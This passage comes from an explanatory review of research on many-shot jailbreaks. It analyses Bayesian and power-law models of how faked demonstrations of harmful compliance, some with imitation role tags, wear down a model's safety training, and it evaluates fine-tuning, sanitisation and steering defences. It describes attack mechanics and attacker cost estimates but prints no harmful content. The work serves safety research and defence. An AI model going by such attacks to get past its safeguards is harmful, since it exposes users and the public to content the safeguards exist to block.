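The Bayesian account assumes that a language model has already learned many tasks from its training text and uses the prompt to infer which one applies. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proved that this can work efficiently if the training text is a mixture of tasks and some mild assumptions hold. They concluded that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than about learning it. On this view, the model already knows how to comply with a harmful request, and a demonstration of compliance is evidence that compliance comes next.

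Two tasks are enough to model a many-shot jailbreak. In the harmful task, the assistant answers every request, and in the safe task, it refuses harmful ones. Before any demonstrations, the model assigns a small prior probability ρ₊ to the harmful task and the remaining probability ρ₋ to the safe task. A demonstration of harmful compliance has probability P₊ under the harmful task and a lower probability P₋ under the safe task.

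Bayes' theorem weights each task by its prior times the probability of everything in the prompt so far. If the demonstrations are independent and equally informative, the weights after n of them are ρ₊P₊^n and ρ₋P₋^n. The odds in favour of the harmful task are therefore

odds = (ρ₊ / ρ₋) · (P₊ / P₋)^n

The probability that the next answer is harmful is the average of P₊ and P₋ under these weights:

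P(harmful) = (ρ₊P₊^(n+1) + ρ₋P₋^(n+1)) / (ρ₊P₊^n + ρ₋P₋^n)

Real demonstrations contain many tokens, and some are more informative than others. Arora and colleagues allow for this by replacing n with En, where E is an efficiency coefficient that they fit to the data. (They call it K, the letter already in use for the floor of the power law.) If E is 0.05, twenty real demonstrations count as one ideal one. With this change, the odds are easiest to read as a logarithm:

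log odds = log(ρ₊ / ρ₋) + n · E · log(P₊ / P₋)

The first term is the model's starting point, much like the intercept of the power law, and the second is how fast demonstrations move the model from that point, much like the slope. Training that only lowers ρ₊ changes only the first term. In a long enough prompt, the second term always outweighs the first, and the probability of a harmful answer levels off at P₊.

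### What a lower prior costs the attacker

In a hypothetical model where each demonstration fits the harmful task three times better than the safe one and E is 0.05, each demonstration multiplies the odds of the harmful task by 3^0.05, or about 1.056. Arora and colleagues fitted values of E from 0.026 to 0.067 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on harmful question sets.

If the harmful task has a prior probability of one in a thousand, the two tasks become equally likely after about 126 demonstrations. The harmful task's probability rises fairly suddenly, from 3% after 63 demonstrations to 97% after 189. If safety training cuts the prior to one in a million, the tasks become equally likely after about 252 demonstrations, so the attacker needs about 126 more to offset a thousandfold reduction in the prior.

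The same improvement gives more protection under a power law. Lowering the probability from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles the NLL, from 6.9 to 13.8. If the power law has no floor, doubling the intercept multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by 2^(1/α), which is 4 when α is 0.5 and 1,024 when α is 0.1. The table compares the Bayesian example with a power law with an exponent of 0.5, using a threshold chosen so that the two match in the first row.

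| Chance of a harmful answer at the start | Demonstrations needed, Bayesian law | Demonstrations needed, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 126 | 126 |
| 1 in 1 million | 252 | about 500 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 377 | about 1,130 |

A developer who trusts the power law has some reason to keep raising the intercept. Under the Bayesian law, however, each further thousandfold cut in the prior always raises the number of demonstrations needed to reach even odds by 126. At the 170 tokens per pair in Ackerman and Panickssery's experiments, that is about 21,000 tokens. To keep the harmful task below even odds throughout a million-token prompt, the prior in this example would need to be about one in 10^140.

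Besides lowering the prior, a developer could train the model to expect a refusal after a run of harmful answers. In Bayesian terms, this adds a third task, in which an assistant complies for a while and then refuses. The demonstrations fit this task exactly as well as they fit the harmful one, so adding more of them doesn't change the odds between the two. If the new task starts out a thousand times as likely as the harmful one, the probability of a harmful answer stays below about one in a thousand at any prompt length.

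The two-task law leaves out this possibility. Anthropic's targeted training used exactly this kind of data and the harmful curves still fell, so the data alone is evidently not enough.

### Suppressing a task in toy models

Arora and colleagues wanted to know which of the law's parameters fine-tuning changes. Nobody knows a commercial model's true priors, so they began with small models trained from scratch on artificial text. Five hidden Markov models, simple random processes that emit symbols as they move between hidden states, each generated a fifth of the text and served as one "task".

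The language models used the GPT-2 design and had 1 to 16 layers. Only those with at least three layers, or 22 million parameters, could learn from examples in the prompt. The fitted priors were roughly equal across the five tasks, as they should have been, and efficiency rose when the examples were longer and so more informative. These checks suggest that the fitted prior and efficiency measure what their names imply, at least in a setting this simple.

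The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text from a single task, as a stand-in for safety training that favours one kind of behaviour. They varied the amount of data from 1% to 100% of five passes through the pretraining text. Small amounts of fine-tuning strongly changed the prior but not the models' knowledge of each task, so examples in the prompt could bring back the other four tasks. With enough fine-tuning, the models also became worse at those four tasks, and examples no longer brought them back.

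Enough supervised training can suppress a behaviour thoroughly, and Arora and colleagues report that larger models needed more of it. The prior took more fine-tuning to change in larger models, but the paper is inconsistent about task knowledge. According to the text, task knowledge changed at about the same point at every size, while according to a chart caption it changed more slowly in larger models. An earlier version of the experiment had also exaggerated the effect of size, because the smallest models had received too little pretraining.

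A second experiment used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO therefore penalises bad answers directly, unlike ordinary supervised training. The preferred text came from the favoured task and the rejected text from the other four.

DPO changed more than the prior, even with only 0.1% to 10% of the data in the same five passes. It lowered the model's ability at all five tasks, including the favoured one. This can happen because DPO rewards only the gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected answers, so a model can improve its score while both become less likely. As training went on, every formula the researchers tried fitted the curves less well.

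These results count against the strong claim that fine-tuning can only change the prior. But they provide little evidence of how much training a real model would need, since the largest toy model had 114 million parameters and the smallest Llama model in the paper has about a billion. The most thorough fine-tuning was also very large relative to pretraining. Arora and colleagues suggest that real instruction tuning may leave task knowledge intact because it uses so much less computing power than pretraining.

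### Llama before and after instruction tuning

Meta publishes Llama 3.1 8B in a Base version, which has only been pretrained, and an Instruct version, which has also been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Arora and colleagues fitted the law to both versions, using three sets of yes-or-no personality questions, two ordinary benchmarks and a new many-shot test made from HarmBench requests.

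An open model without safety training wrote the harmful answers for the new test. Every answer began with the same phrase, and the researchers measured only the probability of that phrase. This avoids using the NLL of a whole answer, which depends mostly on the answer's wording. A smaller problem is that a model that sees the phrase in every demonstration may copy it without becoming more willing to help.

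The Instruct version had lower priors than the Base version for all four unsafe behaviours, but with enough demonstrations, the fitted probability of the harmful task approached its maximum in both. Arora and colleagues conclude that alignment reduces the prior probability of harmful behaviour "but not its learnability".

The fitted values in their appendix are less tidy than this. Here are the efficiency coefficients for the four unsafe behaviours:

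| Question set | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 |

Efficiency (E) more than doubled on HarmBench and fell by more than half on the personality questions. E alone doesn't give the speed of learning, because the law multiplies it by log(P₊/P₋), and P₊ changed too. On HarmBench, P₊ fell from 0.85 to 0.39, so the probability of the opening phrase levelled off much lower in Instruct.

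Something other than the prior had therefore changed. The conclusion still holds in the looser sense that matters to a developer, which is that the model could still learn the harmful behaviours from the prompt. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of safety training, because instruction tuning trained the model to hold a conversation as well, which could easily affect how it processes a series of questions and answers.

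### How well the law fits

Other formulas describe the same curves about as well. Arora and colleagues compared their formula with Anil and colleagues' power law, its modified version, and an S-shaped logistic curve. Across seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters, the average errors of the four formulas ranged from 16.0% to 16.8% of the mean probability, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

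The Bayesian law gave the best forecasts when the researchers fitted each formula to the first 5% of the toy models' curves and predicted the rest. Its error was 4.9%, against 6.2% for the power law. The advantage shrank as they used more data. When they fitted the formulas to half of each curve, the Bayesian law was the most accurate for only one of five model sizes.

None of the formulas fit the HarmBench curves well, and these curves are the closest to a real jailbreak. The Bayesian law's error on them ranged from 19% of the mean probability for Llama 3.1 8B to 121% for one of the Gemma models, compared with 11% or less on every personality set. The comparison between Base and Instruct used Llama 3.1 8B, but even a 19% error makes small differences between fitted parameters unreliable.

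Arora and colleagues found results compatible with language models being Bayesian learners, but they say they have not proved that the models are. The worked example above likewise only illustrates how the effects would add up if the law were right.

### Evidence that counts for less as it accumulates

The law assumes that the hundredth demonstration is as informative as the first. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, dropped this assumption. In their version,

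log odds = b + γ · n^(1−δ)

where b is the starting point, γ is the strength of the evidence and δ controls how quickly extra demonstrations lose value. If δ is zero, every demonstration counts equally, as in the original law.

They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 128 demonstrations of five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism. They also used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations to push it towards or away from a behaviour. Steering towards a persona moved the whole learning curve to the left, so fewer demonstrations were needed, and steering away moved it to the right. The theory predicts this effect from a change of prior.

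The formula predicted the number of demonstrations at which a persona would take over, with a correlation of 0.97 between predicted and actual values. The researchers tested it on steering strengths they had left out of the fit. This result does not show that the formula works for prompts with more than 128 demonstrations, or for answers longer than "yes" or "no".

Lowering the prior protects a model more when each extra demonstration adds less evidence than the one before. In the earlier example, a thousandfold cut in the prior raised the number of demonstrations an attacker needs from 126 to 252. If δ were 0.3, with γ adjusted to keep the first figure at 126, the same cut would raise it to about 340. Whether a lower prior adds to the number of demonstrations needed or multiplies it is therefore a matter of degree, and depends on δ, which researchers have to measure for each model and behaviour.

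Newer models show a similar pattern. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, applied the same theory to models that accept both images and text. They, too, treat alignment as lowering the prior of a harmful mode without reducing it to zero. On GPT-5.4, their attack succeeded 11% of the time with no text demonstrations, 29% with four and 47% with twelve. The attack also used other techniques, so these are not rates for a plain many-shot jailbreak.

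If we treat those rates as the probability of the harmful mode, the first four demonstrations raised the log odds by about 1.2 and the next eight by only about 0.8. Later demonstrations therefore seem to add less evidence than earlier ones, whereas the simplest version of the theory predicts that each adds the same amount.

The account may also explain why a broad mix of subjects worked better against Claude 2.0 than a narrow one. Demonstrations on the same subject partly repeat each other, so each adds less new evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that eight demonstrations from a single category succeeded 26% of the time on GPT-5.4, while eight from different categories succeeded 42% of the time. Safe demonstrations were evidence in the other direction, and when six of the eight were safe, the success rate was 12%, close to the rate with no demonstrations.

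Zhang and colleagues checked more directly by looking for two modes inside one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B. A statistical model with two clusters described its internal activations better than models with one, three or four. This suggests two modes of behaviour, but the activations came from prompts with different kinds of demonstrations, so the clusters could just as easily reflect differences between the prompts.

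### A toy model of attention

Anil and colleagues instead asked whether the structure of a language model alone could produce a power law, with no assumptions about tasks or evidence. Attention is the part of the model that moves information between positions in a text. Each attention head takes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens.

In their toy model, early layers gather the information in each demonstration onto its last token. One attention head in a middle layer then attends equally to all of these last tokens, averaging the information they hold. Later layers combine this average with the final question to produce the answer.

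If an attacker picks demonstrations at random, the average settles down as their number grows, with a typical error proportional to 1/√n. Errors in opposite directions are equally common, so their direct effects on the success rate cancel out. What survives is the effect of the squared error, which shrinks as 1/n:

average success rate ≈ limit + c/n

where c is a constant. The researchers also found a second source of a 1/n term. Language models give some attention to the special token that marks the start of a text, and its share shrinks in roughly the same way as demonstrations fill the prompt.

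In this picture the exponent comes from the averaging, so fine-tuning that changes only the later layers can alter the limit and the constant c but not the exponent. That would explain why the slope doesn't change. But fine-tuning could still protect the model against longer prompts if it made the later layers respond to the average harmful demonstration with a refusal, because the limit would then be safe.

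The model fits Claude 2.0's success rates on deception requests poorly. If the formula held from the first demonstration and the highest measured rate, 73%, were the limit, the rate would have reached about 64% by the eighth demonstration, but it was only 1.17%. The derivation applies only to large n, so this comparison is a little unfair, but the later rates don't fit well either. Those at 64 and 128 demonstrations imply a limit of about 66%, which the measured rate had passed by 205 demonstrations.

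Arora and colleagues also object that the toy model predicts a curve that levels off only at the far end, while formulas that level off at both ends fit real models better than the plain power law. They conclude that the toy model can't be the real mechanism, although this is a strong conclusion to draw from such small differences in fit. Anil and colleagues present the model only as a demonstration that simple attention can produce power laws, and leave testing it to future work.

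### Drift inside the model

Chen and colleagues studied how a model's activations change as harmful demonstrations accumulate. They put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 demonstrations before a fixed harmful request and recorded the activations at the last token. To visualize the results, they projected the activations onto two axes that capture the main differences between ordinary harmful and harmless prompts.

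In both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the request's activations lay among those of harmful prompts after one demonstration. They moved further toward the harmless side as the number of demonstrations increased, and formed a separate cluster there after sixteen. Chen and colleagues infer that the model gradually stops representing the request as something to refuse.

The drift is a useful observation, but it does not show that a request's position on this map determines the answer. Qwen's cluster had crossed over completely by 16 demonstrations, yet Qwen still refused most harmful requests at 32. (The paper gives the attack's success rate at that length as 22.0% in one place and 39.5% in another.) Repeating the measurement with harmless demonstrations of the same length and style would show how much of the movement comes from the harmful content rather than the format.

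Chen and colleagues go on to argue that the drift amounts to implicit fine-tuning. In their account, reading N harmful demonstrations changes the model's activations in the same way as briefly training it on those N examples would. Training works by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. They write the shifted activation for a request x as

Z\*(x) = Z(x; θ − (η/N) · Σgᵢ)

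where θ stands for the model's weights, η for the size of the step and gᵢ for the gradient on demonstration i. They then simplify the right-hand side with a first-order approximation, which is accurate when the step is small.

The approximation correctly describes how a small training step would change the activations. It cannot show that reading a prompt has the same effect, because the formula defines the shifted activation as the result of a training step. To connect the two, the paper relies on earlier work that expresses the influence of each prompt token as a small change to a layer's weights. Expressing the influence this way does not by itself show that the change equals the one that training on harmful answers would produce.

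Two further details of the theory are hard to reconcile with the drift it is meant to explain. First, the formula averages the gradients by dividing by N. For similar demonstrations, the average stays about the same size however many there are, so sixteen should move the request about as far as one, unless η grows with the length of the prompt. Second, the approximation holds only for small movements, and crossing from the harmful region to the harmless one is a large movement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that the theory is an approximation and does not capture every detail of a model's architecture or training.

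*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) showed that attention has a mathematical form resembling gradient descent, and reported that in-context learning and fine-tuning behaved similarly in several respects on real tasks. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) questioned the comparison in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, pointing out that supporting studies had often used hand-built weights or models trained specifically to learn from examples.

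Shen and colleagues compared the two processes in LLaMA-7B, an ordinary pretrained model, and found that the processes differed in how the order of the demonstrations affected them and in how they changed the model's output probabilities. Chen and colleagues cite this paper as part of the evidence for their theory, though its findings suggest the opposite.

The drift fits the Bayesian account equally well, since the activations could reflect the odds between a harmful task and a safe one. Chen and colleagues used their theory to build a defence that adds a refusal example to the end of the prompt. This defence doesn't distinguish between the two accounts either, because a Bayesian learner would treat the refusal example as evidence for the safe task.

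## A fine-tuning recipe that flattened the curve

None of the four kinds of training that Anil and colleagues tried noticeably reduced the slope for harmful answers. In 2025, Ackerman and Panickssery did flatten it by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's open model with 8 billion parameters, on about 4,000 examples. Panickssery had also worked on Anil and colleagues' Anthropic paper, so the second team had firsthand knowledge of the first experiment.

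The training worked well at every prompt length the researchers tried, and the model could still learn a harmless task from examples. But their longest test prompts had only 48 demonstrations, and they projected the model's resistance to longer attacks rather than measuring it.

### The training data

Ackerman and Panickssery built their attacks from two sets of questions. The first, which they call Harmful1, pairs harmful requests with answers that comply. The second is the insults set from Anthropic's experiments, in which an assistant answers harmless questions with abuse. Both sets also include a good answer to each question. To make a training example, they picked a question, put other questions with bad answers in front of it, and ended with its good answer. Each example had 8 to 49 of these demonstrations for Harmful1 and 8 to 65 for insults.

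Half of these attacks used Llama's real role tags. The other half put the whole fake conversation inside a single user message, with imitation tags picked at random from a list of plausible ones. Some prompts kept the same imitation tags throughout and others mixed them, because an attacker could do either.

The rest of the data was meant to protect the model's other abilities. It included ordinary conversations about science and everyday life, and a small set of number-sequence problems in which the user gives several examples and the model has to work out the pattern.

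In the attack examples, the researchers calculated the training loss only on the final, safe answer. The model read the harmful answers but was not trained to predict them. In the ordinary conversations, every assistant turn counted towards the loss.

They stopped at about 4,000 examples because the loss on unseen examples levelled off at that point in pilot runs. They made 24 attacks of each length from each set, or about 2,400 in total if they used every length in the two ranges. They updated all the model's layers in one pass through the data, with a low learning rate. Since no prompt was longer than 8,192 tokens, training used at most 33 million tokens, about a thirtieth of the 1.07 billion in Anthropic's targeted supervised training.

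### How the slopes changed

The researchers tested with 100 final questions from each set and 0 to 48 demonstrations, in steps of two. They held back some Harmful1 and insults questions from training for these tests. They also added two sets of harmful requests from other sources, Harmful2 and Harmful3, which they did not use in training.

The table gives the gradient of each NLL curve. A negative number means that harmful answers became more likely as the prompt grew.

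| Question set | In training? | Untuned, genuine tags | Untuned, imitation tags | Fine-tuned, genuine tags | Fine-tuned, imitation tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful1 | Yes | −0.056 | −0.046 | −0.029 | −0.033 |
| Harmful2 | No | −0.032 | −0.011 | +0.036 | +0.010 |
| Harmful3 | No | −0.036 | −0.025 | +0.006 | +0.003 |
| Insults | Yes | −0.057 | −0.062 | +0.003 | +0.027 |

With genuine tags, fine-tuning brought the slope to about zero on Harmful3 and insults. On Harmful2, it reversed the slope, so each extra demonstration made the harmful answer slightly less likely. A model would behave this way if it had learned to treat a run of harmful answers as a warning.

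On Harmful1, the slope roughly halved but stayed clearly below zero. This is odd because Harmful1 was in the training data, yet the curves ended up flatter on Harmful2 and Harmful3, which were not. The model may still have been learning the style of the Harmful1 answers from the demonstrations, which lowers their NLL even if the model is no more willing to comply. The answers it wrote fit this explanation.

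The intercepts changed much less consistently. Fine-tuning raised them on Harmful1 and insults but lowered them slightly on Harmful2 (from 1.48 to 1.43) and Harmful3 (from 1.54 to 1.43).

### The answers the model wrote

Ackerman and Panickssery also had both versions of the model answer the final questions after the longest prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each answer was appropriate. Where they disagreed, the table gives both figures as a range.

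| Question set | Demonstrations | Untuned, genuine tags | Untuned, imitation tags | Fine-tuned, genuine tags | Fine-tuned, imitation tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful1 | 48 | 54–56% | 99% | 98% | 97–98% |
| Harmful2 | 48 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful3 | 28 | 78–79% | 100% | 96% | 99–100% |
| Insults | 48 | 3–4% | 27–46% | 97–100% | 98–99% |

These results are more convincing than the slopes, because they don't depend on the wording of a prepared answer. The untuned model gave inappropriate answers to nearly half of the Harmful1 questions and insulted the user almost every time. After training, it rarely did either. The gains on Harmful2 and Harmful3 show that it had learned something more general than its training questions.

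The fine-tuned model's few remaining failures on Harmful1 probably had little to do with the attack. The judges rated 96–98% of its answers appropriate with no demonstrations in the prompt, about the same as with 48. The demonstrations no longer measurably changed its behaviour, even though the NLL of the prepared answers was still falling.

The Harmful3 results are less consistent. The fine-tuned model's score was 99–100% with no demonstrations, 92–93% with four and 96% with 28. The dip at four could be chance, since each point is a single answer. But the training attacks all had at least eight demonstrations, so a useful follow-up would test whether very short attacks succeed against a model trained only on longer ones.

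The test can't rule out rare failures, because a perfect score on 100 questions is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The researchers also used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token, so each prompt produced only one answer. An attacker who sampled many answers to the same prompt might find a harmful one that this test would miss.

Harmful2 and Harmful3 are also fairly close to the training data, since they consist of harmful requests followed by compliant answers. The researchers did not test a new kind of behaviour, such as the malevolent personality questions that Anthropic used. The training generalised to new collections of harmful requests, but nobody knows whether it would generalise to other behaviours a developer might want to prevent.

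### What input sanitisation achieved alone

Sanitisation, which forces the attacker to use imitation tags, was enough to stop the attack on the three harmful sets. The untuned model already gave appropriate answers 99–100% of the time on these sets, so fine-tuning had almost nothing left to improve. Fine-tuning added a large benefit only on the fourth set, insults, where it raised appropriate answers from 27–46% to 98–99%.

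Ackerman and Panickssery recommend using both defences together. The combination gave the highest NLLs on three of the sets, but each defence alone already scored close to 100% on the harmful questions, so the judged answers can't show whether combining them is any safer in practice.

Sanitisation may work less well on a stronger model. The researchers suspect that Llama 8B resisted the imitation tags partly because it could not interpret them. A model that doesn't recognise a series of questions and answers can't continue it. A larger model would probably recognise the format. Anil and colleagues found that Claude 2.0 was easier to jailbreak with altered tags than with the usual ones. A product that relied on sanitisation could therefore become easier to jailbreak if it later switched to a better model.

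The two papers' results on tags conflict less than they appear to. Ackerman and Panickssery present their flatter slopes as contradicting Anthropic's finding that new tags leave the slope unchanged. But Anthropic tested new tags only on insults, where Llama's slope did not flatten either (−0.057 with genuine tags and −0.062 with imitation ones). The results do disagree about the intercept, because altered tags helped the attacker against Claude but hindered the attacker against Llama, as one would expect if Claude was better at reading them.

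The test was also fairly lenient. The researchers picked imitation tags at random, so the results reflect a typical choice, but an attacker could try dozens of formats and keep the one that worked best.

Fine-tuning builds the defence into the weights, so an open model like Llama keeps it even when someone downloads the model and runs it without sanitising the input. The defence is not permanent, though, because anyone with the weights can also train the model to drop its refusals.

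### The projection to 256 demonstrations

The researchers estimate that the fine-tuned model would start to fail on Harmful1 at about 256 (2⁸) demonstrations. They say this is roughly four times what fits in the model's context window, which they give as 8,192 tokens.

Meta's official model card, *Llama 3.1 8B*, lists a context length of 128,000 tokens, much larger than the paper's figure. Meta's developer page, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes an increase from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models. The paper's figure therefore seems to describe the previous generation of Llama, or a limit the researchers set for their own experiments.

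Each question-and-answer pair takes up about 170 tokens, so 256 demonstrations fill roughly 43,000 tokens, or about a third of the documented context window. The full window would hold around 750 demonstrations. Anyone with enough computing power could therefore test the projection on the same model. The experiment covers only about a sixteenth of the length an attacker could use with this model.

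The projection is shaky because it assumes, on weak evidence, that jailbreaks begin when the NLL drops to about 1.0. The researchers chose this threshold by comparing two results from the untuned model on Harmful1. The model gave appropriate answers almost every time with 48 demonstrations and imitation tags, and about 94% of the time with four demonstrations and genuine tags. They took the 94% as a sign that jailbreaks were beginning. But the untuned model scored 92–95% with no demonstrations, so the failures at four demonstrations look like its ordinary error rate.

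The other result is a problem for the threshold too, because it shows that an NLL below 1.0 doesn't guarantee a successful attack. According to the fitted line, the NLL of harmful answers with imitation tags had already fallen below 1.0 by 48 demonstrations, yet 99% of the model's answers were appropriate.

Small errors in the slope also change the estimate a lot. If the fitted value starts at 1.25 and drops by 0.029 with each doubling of the demonstrations, it reaches 1.0 after 8.6 doublings, or about 390 demonstrations, which is close to the paper's result. The ends of the slope's 95% confidence interval, −0.034 and −0.023, give about 160 and 1,900 demonstrations. This range doesn't include uncertainty about the threshold or about whether the line stays straight.

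Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that the curve might bend downwards in longer prompts, but argue that this is unlikely because Anthropic saw no change of slope up to hundreds of demonstrations. However, Anthropic tested models without this kind of training. A model that has learned to resist attacks of up to 49 or 65 demonstrations might behave differently beyond the lengths it trained on.

### Why the result differs from Anthropic's

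Ackerman and Panickssery think their training succeeded because it included examples with imitation tags. They report that without those examples, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. This is plausible, since varying the tags leaves the harmful answers as the most reliable sign of an attack.

This can't be the whole explanation, because it covers only failures on unfamiliar prompts. After Anthropic's targeted training, the curves fell about as steeply as before even on the types of prompt the model had trained on. Varied tags might still help on familiar prompts by leading the model to learn a different rule, but to show this, researchers would need to train the same model with and without varied tags and compare the slopes on both kinds of prompt.

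Many other things differed between the two experiments:

| | Anthropic | Ackerman and Panickssery |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude models, not public | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, already trained to refuse |
| Demonstrations in training attacks | Up to 10 | 8 to 65 |
| Training method | Supervised and reinforcement learning | Supervised only |
| NLL | Total for the answer | Average per token |
| Judged answers after targeted training | None in the paper | 100 per question set |

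The longer training attacks may have mattered as much as the tags. Supervised training changes a model most when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The untuned Llama often failed after dozens of demonstrations, so training on long attacks could correct many failures, while training on short attacks that it would have refused anyway would change it very little.

The difference in how they measured NLL is less likely to explain the result, because it doesn't account for the model going from insulting nearly everyone to almost nobody. The two experiments could still agree more than their slopes suggest. If Anthropic's trained models had also written 100 answers for judging after 48 demonstrations, many of those answers might have been safe too.

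The Llama experiment refutes the general claim that supervised fine-tuning can't change the slope. The same recipe would need to be tested on a much larger model to show that it works there, because Anil and colleagues found that larger models tended to learn harmful behaviour from fewer demonstrations.

### Steering, and a variant the researchers rejected

Ackerman and Panickssery first tried to stop the attack by changing the model's internal activity. They used activation steering and a related technique they call "colouring", which adds a vector to the tokens the model reads to change how it processes them. They used vectors for the user and assistant roles, hoping the model would stop treating the attacker's fake assistant turns as its own. The approach did not work well enough as a defence.

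Another variant flattened the slopes very effectively. For some of the attack examples, the researchers calculated the loss on the fake assistant's harmful answers as well as on the final safe one, so the model learned to predict harmful text from the fake assistant and a safe answer from the real one. They wanted to sharpen the distinction between the two speakers so that nothing the fake one did would affect the real one.

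This variant also did well on the judged answers and the ability tests, but the researchers abandoned it because it might have taught the model to produce harmful content. Their caution seems right, since training had made harmful answers more likely in one setting and relied on the model to keep that setting separate from all others. An attacker would only need a prompt that made the model confuse the two speakers, and the earlier experiments on role tags suggest that such prompts exist. Tests on ordinary attacks might not reveal this weakness.

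### Does blocking the attack damage in-context learning?

Anil and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect any successful defence to harm useful abilities as well. Harmful answers and correct answers to harmless questions follow similar curves, so the same internal machinery may produce both. In that case, a model that no longer learns harmful behaviour from a prompt may also get worse at learning translation, classification or a company's preferred format. They wrote that protecting a model without compromising in-context learning "may prove challenging".

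The weak point in the argument is the assumption that training against many-shot jailbreaks would damage a model's ability to learn from examples because both use the same machinery. The model could use that machinery to recognise a pattern in both cases, with the content determining whether it continues the pattern, just as a person can follow the pattern in a series of insults without adding another. Training would then need to change only what the model does with the pattern, and its ability to learn from examples could survive.

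The researchers tested this with a parity task. Each example in the prompt consists of 16 ones and zeros followed by 16 labels, "even" or "odd". The prompt never explains the rule, so the model has to infer it from the examples. In pilot tests, the model did better with more examples, up to a point. With between 1 and 64 examples, the fine-tuned model did essentially as well as the untuned one. This is good evidence against the strong claim that flattening the harmful curve must flatten every other curve too.

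The parity task is only one test, though, and a favourable one. Like the number-sequence problems included in the training data to preserve in-context learning, it involves inferring a rule from strings of symbols. A harder test would use examples that look more like an attack, such as the sample assistant replies developers often write to show a model how to behave, perhaps in an unusual tone or format. A model that has learned to disregard earlier assistant turns might ignore those samples, and neither the parity task nor the researchers' other tests would detect this.

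### Conversation quality and over-refusal

On MT-Bench, which uses GPT-4 to score two-turn conversations out of ten, the untuned model averaged 7.85 and the fine-tuned model 7.73, a difference that is not statistically significant. The fine-tuned model did slightly better on the first turn and 0.33 points worse on the second (95% confidence interval from 0.94 worse to 0.28 better). These results rule out a collapse in quality, but not a moderate decline in longer exchanges.

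Over-refusal went down. The researchers took 200 harmless but suspicious-looking requests and 200 harmful ones from OR-Bench, a public test. The fine-tuned model refused significantly fewer of the harmless requests and at least as many of the harmful ones, so training on attacks evidently had not made it refuse requests just because they contained alarming words.

OR-Bench requests, however, have no demonstrations before them. The greater risk with this training is that a model will refuse a harmless question because of what came earlier in the prompt. The insults set comes closest to testing this, since its final questions are harmless and follow a series of abusive answers. But the judges assessed only whether an answer went against normal safety training, so an unnecessary refusal would have counted as appropriate. Anthropic's training data covered this case directly by ending some prompts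 full of harmful answers with a harmless question and a helpful reply.

The clearest drawback appeared in long, ordinary conversations. The judges compared pairs of answers from the two models, seeing each pair twice in opposite orders.

| Type of conversation | Preferred fine-tuned | Preferred untuned |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests and refusals, from Harmful1 | 48–52% | 29–36% |
| Harmful requests and refusals, from Harmful2 | 67–70% | 11–15% |
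| Harmless questions and polite answers | 20–23% | 52–59% |
| Real conversations from Chatbot Arena | 18–22% | 53% |

Both judges preferred the fine-tuned model's refusals, although on Harmful1 only GPT-4 Turbo's preference was statistically significant. The untuned model tended to give a short, generic refusal, while the fine-tuned one mentioned what the user had asked for and often suggested a legitimate alternative. But in ordinary conversations, both judges preferred the untuned model by more than two to one. Ackerman and Panickssery read the answers and found that the fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists.

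When the judges rated each answer separately, they found no significant difference in appropriateness between the two models. On the Chatbot Arena conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet approved 88% of the fine-tuned model's answers and 93% of the untuned model's, while GPT-4 Turbo approved 69% and 78%. The researchers say neither model wrote anything truly inappropriate, so GPT-4 Turbo was probably marking answers down for faults unrelated to safety. Its figures for this set are therefore weak evidence about risk, though both judges approved fewer of the fine-tuned model's answers.

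The change in style probably came from the ordinary conversations in the training data. Every assistant turn in those conversations counted towards the loss, so the model learned to write like the two small datasets they came from and lost some of the style Meta had trained into it. Ackerman and Panickssery expect the problem to shrink if a developer adds the attack examples to its normal safety training, which would include a larger and more varied set of conversations. A developer could test this explanation with one training run on the ordinary conversations alone. If the judges disliked that model's answers just as much, learning to resist the attack would not be the cause.

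## Whether training on short attacks protects against longer ones

The fine-tuning recipe that flattened the curve worked against attacks about as long as those in its training data, but an attacker can write longer ones. A million-token context window holds about 5,900 question-and-answer pairs of 170 tokens each, and 33 prompts of that size would contain as many tokens as the whole training run. Developers would much rather train on short attacks, provided the protection carries over to long ones.

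### What the two main experiments can show

Anil and colleagues trained on attacks of one to ten demonstrations and tested with up to 30, partly to see whether the difference in length mattered. If training had worked only at the lengths it covered, the curve for harmful answers would have been flat up to ten demonstrations and then fallen. Instead, it fell throughout, even at the lengths used in training, so there was no flat stretch that could have continued past ten.

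The higher intercept did carry over to longer attacks. When C rises and α stays the same, the first term of the power law grows by the same percentage at 30 demonstrations as at three, so training on short attacks gave some protection at three times the training length.

Ackerman and Panickssery did not test their defence on attacks longer than those in training. The fine-tuned model's results stayed flat as the number of demonstrations grew, but the test prompts stopped at 48 demonstrations, just short of the longest training attacks. The experiment does show that the defence works on new questions at lengths seen in training, and on attacks with fewer than eight demonstrations, the minimum in training. With four insulting demonstrations in the prompt, the untuned model answered appropriately 58% of the time and the fine-tuned model 98%.

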